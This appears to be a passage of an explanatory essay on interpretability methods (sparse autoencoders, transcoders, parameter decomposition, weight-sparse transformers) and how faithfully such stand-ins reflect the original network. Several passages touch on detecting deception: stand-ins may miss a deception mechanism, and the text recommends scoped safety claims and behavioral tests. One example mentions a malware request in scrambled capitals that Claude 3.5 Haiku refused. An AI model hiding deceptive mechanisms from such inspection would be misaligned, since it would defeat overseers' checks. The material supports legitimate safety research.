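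In another 2025 comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks to compare ways of reading information out of a language model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that an elaborate tool called a sparse autoencoder did no better than logistic regression. But both methods worked on the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, so the logistic regression would have no inputs without the network. The result is a reason to prefer a simple tool for reading a network, but it doesn't show that a simple model could replace one.

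The bank needs a narrow task, meaning one where a few recognizable features of the input carry most of the information. A task with a yes-or-no answer isn't necessarily narrow. Deciding whether a program contains a bug, for example, can require most of what a language model has learned about code. The bank can find out whether its task is narrow only by building the simple model and testing it.

### Sparse autoencoders

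Researchers who want to understand a general model usually build readable stand-ins for parts of it. Most language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token. These numbers are hard to interpret because each can be involved in many unrelated concepts.

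A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, built one for OpenAI's GPT-4 as follows:

1. They ran text through GPT-4 and recorded the residual stream, *x*, five-sixths of the way through the network.
2. The autoencoder's encoder gave each of 16 million dictionary entries, called latents, a score based on *x*.
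3. It kept the *k* highest scores and set the rest to zero.
4. Each latent has its own fixed list of numbers. The decoder multiplied these lists by the scores and added them up to get a reconstruction, *x̂*.
5. Training on 40 billion tokens adjusted the encoder and decoder to make the squared difference between *x* and *x̂* as small as possible.

In symbols, the scores are *z* = TopK(*W*_enc(*x* − *b*)) and the reconstruction is *x̂* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*. The autoencoder is a kind of surrogate, because it is trained to reproduce the network's internal state without access to correct answers. People then read texts that activate a latent and try to name it, which they can easily get wrong. For example, one latent responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an automatic test of explanations still gave the broader label "stop" a high score.

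To measure what the reconstruction loses, researchers run the network on new text, replace *x* with *x̂*, and run the remaining layers as usual. The performance gap is the resulting increase in the network's log loss in predicting the next token.

A common way to report this gap was to compare it with the damage from setting *x* to zero:

share recovered = (*L*_zero − *L*_autoencoder) / (*L*_zero − *L*_original).

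By this measure the GPT-4 autoencoder recovered 98.2%. But Gao and colleagues point out that setting the residual stream to zero is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. If zeroing raised the loss from 2 to 12, for example, an autoencoder that recovered 98.2% would still leave the loss 0.18 too high. They preferred to estimate how much computation it would take to train a language model with the same loss as GPT-4 has when it runs on the reconstruction. They found it would take 10% of the computation OpenAI had used to train GPT-4.

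The 98.2% and the 10% describe the same autoencoder, so readers need to know which measure a figure uses. The 10% also reflects a change at only one point in the network. GPT-4's own layers still ran before and after that point, so the autoencoder had not replaced any of them.

### Cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder does take over some of the network's work. It reads an MLP's input and predicts its output, so researchers can remove the MLP and use the transcoder instead. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all of a model's MLPs at once with a cross-layer transcoder. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Their method has four steps:

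1. At each layer, a large set of features reads the residual stream. A feature is active only if its score exceeds a threshold.
2. An active feature contributes to the predicted MLP output at its own layer and at every later layer. The prediction for layer ℓ is *ŷ*_ℓ = *W*_{1→ℓ}*a*₁ + *W*_{2→ℓ}*a*₂ + … + *W*_{ℓ→ℓ}*a*_ℓ, where *a*₁ lists the feature activations at layer 1, and so on.
3. Training minimizes the squared difference between *ŷ* and the real MLP outputs, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.
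4. The researchers then run the network with *ŷ* in place of every MLP output. They leave the attention blocks as they were.

These are the results for their largest transcoders:

| | Small 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

For the 18-layer model, the researchers chose test prompts that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of these prompts, so the replacement was right on half of them and the original on all. This 50-point gap isn't an estimate for ordinary text, because the selection excluded both the easy tokens and the ones the original got wrong.

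One reason for the gap is that errors build up. The transcoder learned from the original network's activations, but in the replacement model each layer receives the slightly wrong output of the layers before it. Errors also build up in networks that process images. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that performance stays close to the original's when transcoders replace only late layers, but declines when they replace every layer for all parts of the image. In *DifFRACT* (2026), researchers replaced all 32 MLPs of an image generator. The pictures kept their overall composition and style but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

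To study a particular prompt, researchers often use a less strict version of the replacement model. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes the full replacement model described above from a local one, which adds each reconstruction error back in. Ameisen and colleagues also fix the attention patterns at the values the original network computed. The local model's output matches the original's exactly only because of these corrections.

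Those corrections can hide the part researchers most want to see. When someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in scrambled capital letters, it refused, but the local model represented the scrambled words almost entirely as error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, their diagram showed the model copying the letter B but not how it identified B as correct, because that happened in the attention patterns.

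### More recent results

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split up a network's weights instead of its activations. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and trained a second network to estimate which pieces matter for each token. Their small language model had four layers and 67 million parameters. It used about 10,000 pieces overall and an average of 205 per token.

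They reported the gap in the same way as the GPT-4 result, as an equivalent share of training compute:

| Version of the network | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces turned down by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with estimated importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with estimated importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

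The last two rows matter most for interpretation, because a person has less to read only when the other pieces are turned off. A rise in loss from 2.71 to 3.02 lowers the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token from 6.7% to 4.9%. Even a modest drop matters, because the loss falls slowly late in training and the last small improvements take most of the compute.

Bushnaq and colleagues note that their 8% to 27% compares well with the 10% for GPT-4, since they replaced nearly the whole network rather than just one layer. But their network is far smaller, and they caution that the two figures are comparable only if both original models made similarly efficient use of their training. They also tested the pieces their method treats as unimportant. If those pieces really don't matter, no change to them should do much harm. But when a search program looked for the most harmful settings,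 the divergence from the original's predictions (0 means identical) was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. The researchers doubt that a good decomposition has to withstand every such attack, but they accept that theirs is "clearly not at all robust" to the longer searches.

A much simpler proxy may be enough for some purposes. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in an MLP, set the rest to zero, and trained a single linear correction for the output. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, replacing the MLP with this proxy preserved the model's next-token predictions better than replacing it with a transcoder, even though the transcoder reproduced the MLP's output more accurately. Some of the detail that transcoders capture therefore has little effect on the model's predictions.

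The neurons did less well at representing specific concepts. The researchers looked for a neuron or transcoder feature that detects a given pair of words, and the best neurons separated texts with and without the pair almost perfectly, with an average AUC of 0.988. But the text that activated each of these neurons most strongly almost never contained the right pair, while for transcoder features it did 75.6% of the time. A high score on a narrow task is therefore poor evidence that part of a network represents the concept being tested.

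### The proxy fidelity problem

Like the surrogates discussed earlier, a stand-in for part of a network can make the same predictions as the original for different reasons.

A stand-in for a neural network may contain features and mechanisms that the original lacks, or lack mechanisms that the original has. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, calls this the proxy fidelity problem. Missing mechanisms matter most when researchers are looking for something dangerous. If they find no mechanism for deception in the stand-in, the original could still have one.

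There is some evidence of both failures. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders on the same layer from different random starting points. About 30% of features had a close match in another run when the transcoders had 32,000 features, but only about 2% did when they had a million. Most of the recurring features matched a single neuron in the original network. A feature that depends on the random start may reflect the transcoder's training more than anything in the network.

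Cross-layer transcoders may also leave out steps. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Separate transcoders for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merged the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer, so the diagram no longer showed this interaction. The shorter diagram is easier to read, but it is wrong about the mechanism if the features do reinforce each other across layers in the original network.

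Researchers can test a proposed mechanism by making the same change in the network and its simpler stand-in, then comparing the effects. When Ameisen and colleagues did this with their local replacement model, the effects one layer after the change had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. Barez and colleagues suggest a related test: take an internal value from one input, insert it while the network processes another, and check whether the output changes as the stand-in predicts. They also suggest training stand-ins to pass this test.

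Passing such tests wouldn't prove that an explanation is complete. Barez and colleagues describe three successive studies of small networks that had learned a type of algebra. The second study found the first one's explanation incomplete, and the third found gaps in both. Researchers disagreed for years about these small networks, so a single convincing explanation of a large language model deserves caution.

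### When the data change

A proxy that works differently from the original model may match it until both are given unfamiliar inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed that this happens with simplified transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*.

Researchers trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The task was to predict the type of the next closing bracket when its opening partner was at least 10 positions back. The network has to use attention to find that opening bracket. It gives each position two lists of numbers, a query and a key, and attends most to the positions whose keys best match the current position's query.

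The researchers then simplified these lists with a standard technique that keeps only the directions in which they vary most. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated the original's accuracy on new patterns.

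Another simplification, which made the network attend only to the single best-matching position, had the opposite effect. The simplified model matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better than it when brackets were nested more deeply than in training. A simplified model that matches the original on one kind of new data may therefore not match it on another.

The problem also appeared in models that predict the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained these on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Agreement between the original and simplified models was lower on the new languages, especially for closing brackets and for names used earlier in the program. Simplifying one attention head, which seems to copy earlier words, reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages.

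A likely explanation is that simplification keeps whatever the network represents most strongly, which may not be everything it needs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. The simplified network still identified the easy feature perfectly with only two dimensions, but it did no better than chance on the hard one with fewer than four.

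These models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger differences. In any case, an analyst who wants to use a stand-in to predict how a network will behave in new situations has to measure the stand-in's fidelity in new situations, preferably of several kinds.

### Networks that are readable from the start

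Another way to avoid the fidelity problem is to train a network that people can read directly. In the terms used for smaller models, this is a direct proxy because it learns from text, not from another network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by setting most of a transformer's weights to zero, keeping only the largest in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections to follow.

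They trained the models on Python code and chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do it with everything else held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense network with the same overall loss.

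The quotation-mark circuit has just 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer produces two signals. One marks any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the network predicts the matching mark.

Understanding a circuit helped the researchers predict new mistakes. In another task, the network works out how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so the signal should weaken as the list gets longer. The researchers therefore expected the network to close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. Long lists also caused this error in dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the researchers had understood the circuit, but they had hand-picked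 the three circuits they studied for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day's work.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for training and use as dense models of similar ability. The researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be interpreted one at a time, which is not true of dense models, but this does not reduce the compute that sparse models need.

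Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside bridges, which convert its activations into the dense model's and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to carry the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second example. They suggest training bridged models on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusals, which would take less work than explaining everything. However, a bridged model is still a stand-in for another network, so it also has the proxy fidelity problem.

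### Which half of the rule still applies

The first half of the rule, to use the simpler model if it does nearly as well, can't be applied to a general language model as a whole. It still applies to narrow jobs such as sorting messages, and to the tools researchers use to study networks. If logistic regression extracts information from a network as well as a sparse autoencoder does, or a few dozen neurons predict the network's output better than a transcoder does, the researcher needs a specific reason, such as finding word pairs, to use the more elaborate tool.

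The second half of the rule applies to the stand-ins. The network that Bushnaq and colleagues took apart performs like one that had about a tenth of the training when only its important pieces are on, so those pieces can't account for everything the rest of the training added. Mechanisms found in a stand-in may still be real, but researchers have to confirm each one in the original network.

Researchers who search a model for circuits should also say how much of it they examined. Barez and colleagues recommend that a safety report say the search found no deception circuit among, for example, the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than say that none exists. They also recommend combining such findings with behavioral tests. For a bank that uses a language model to answer customers, those tests matter more than any diagram of the model's features, because they are run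 on the model that customers actually use.
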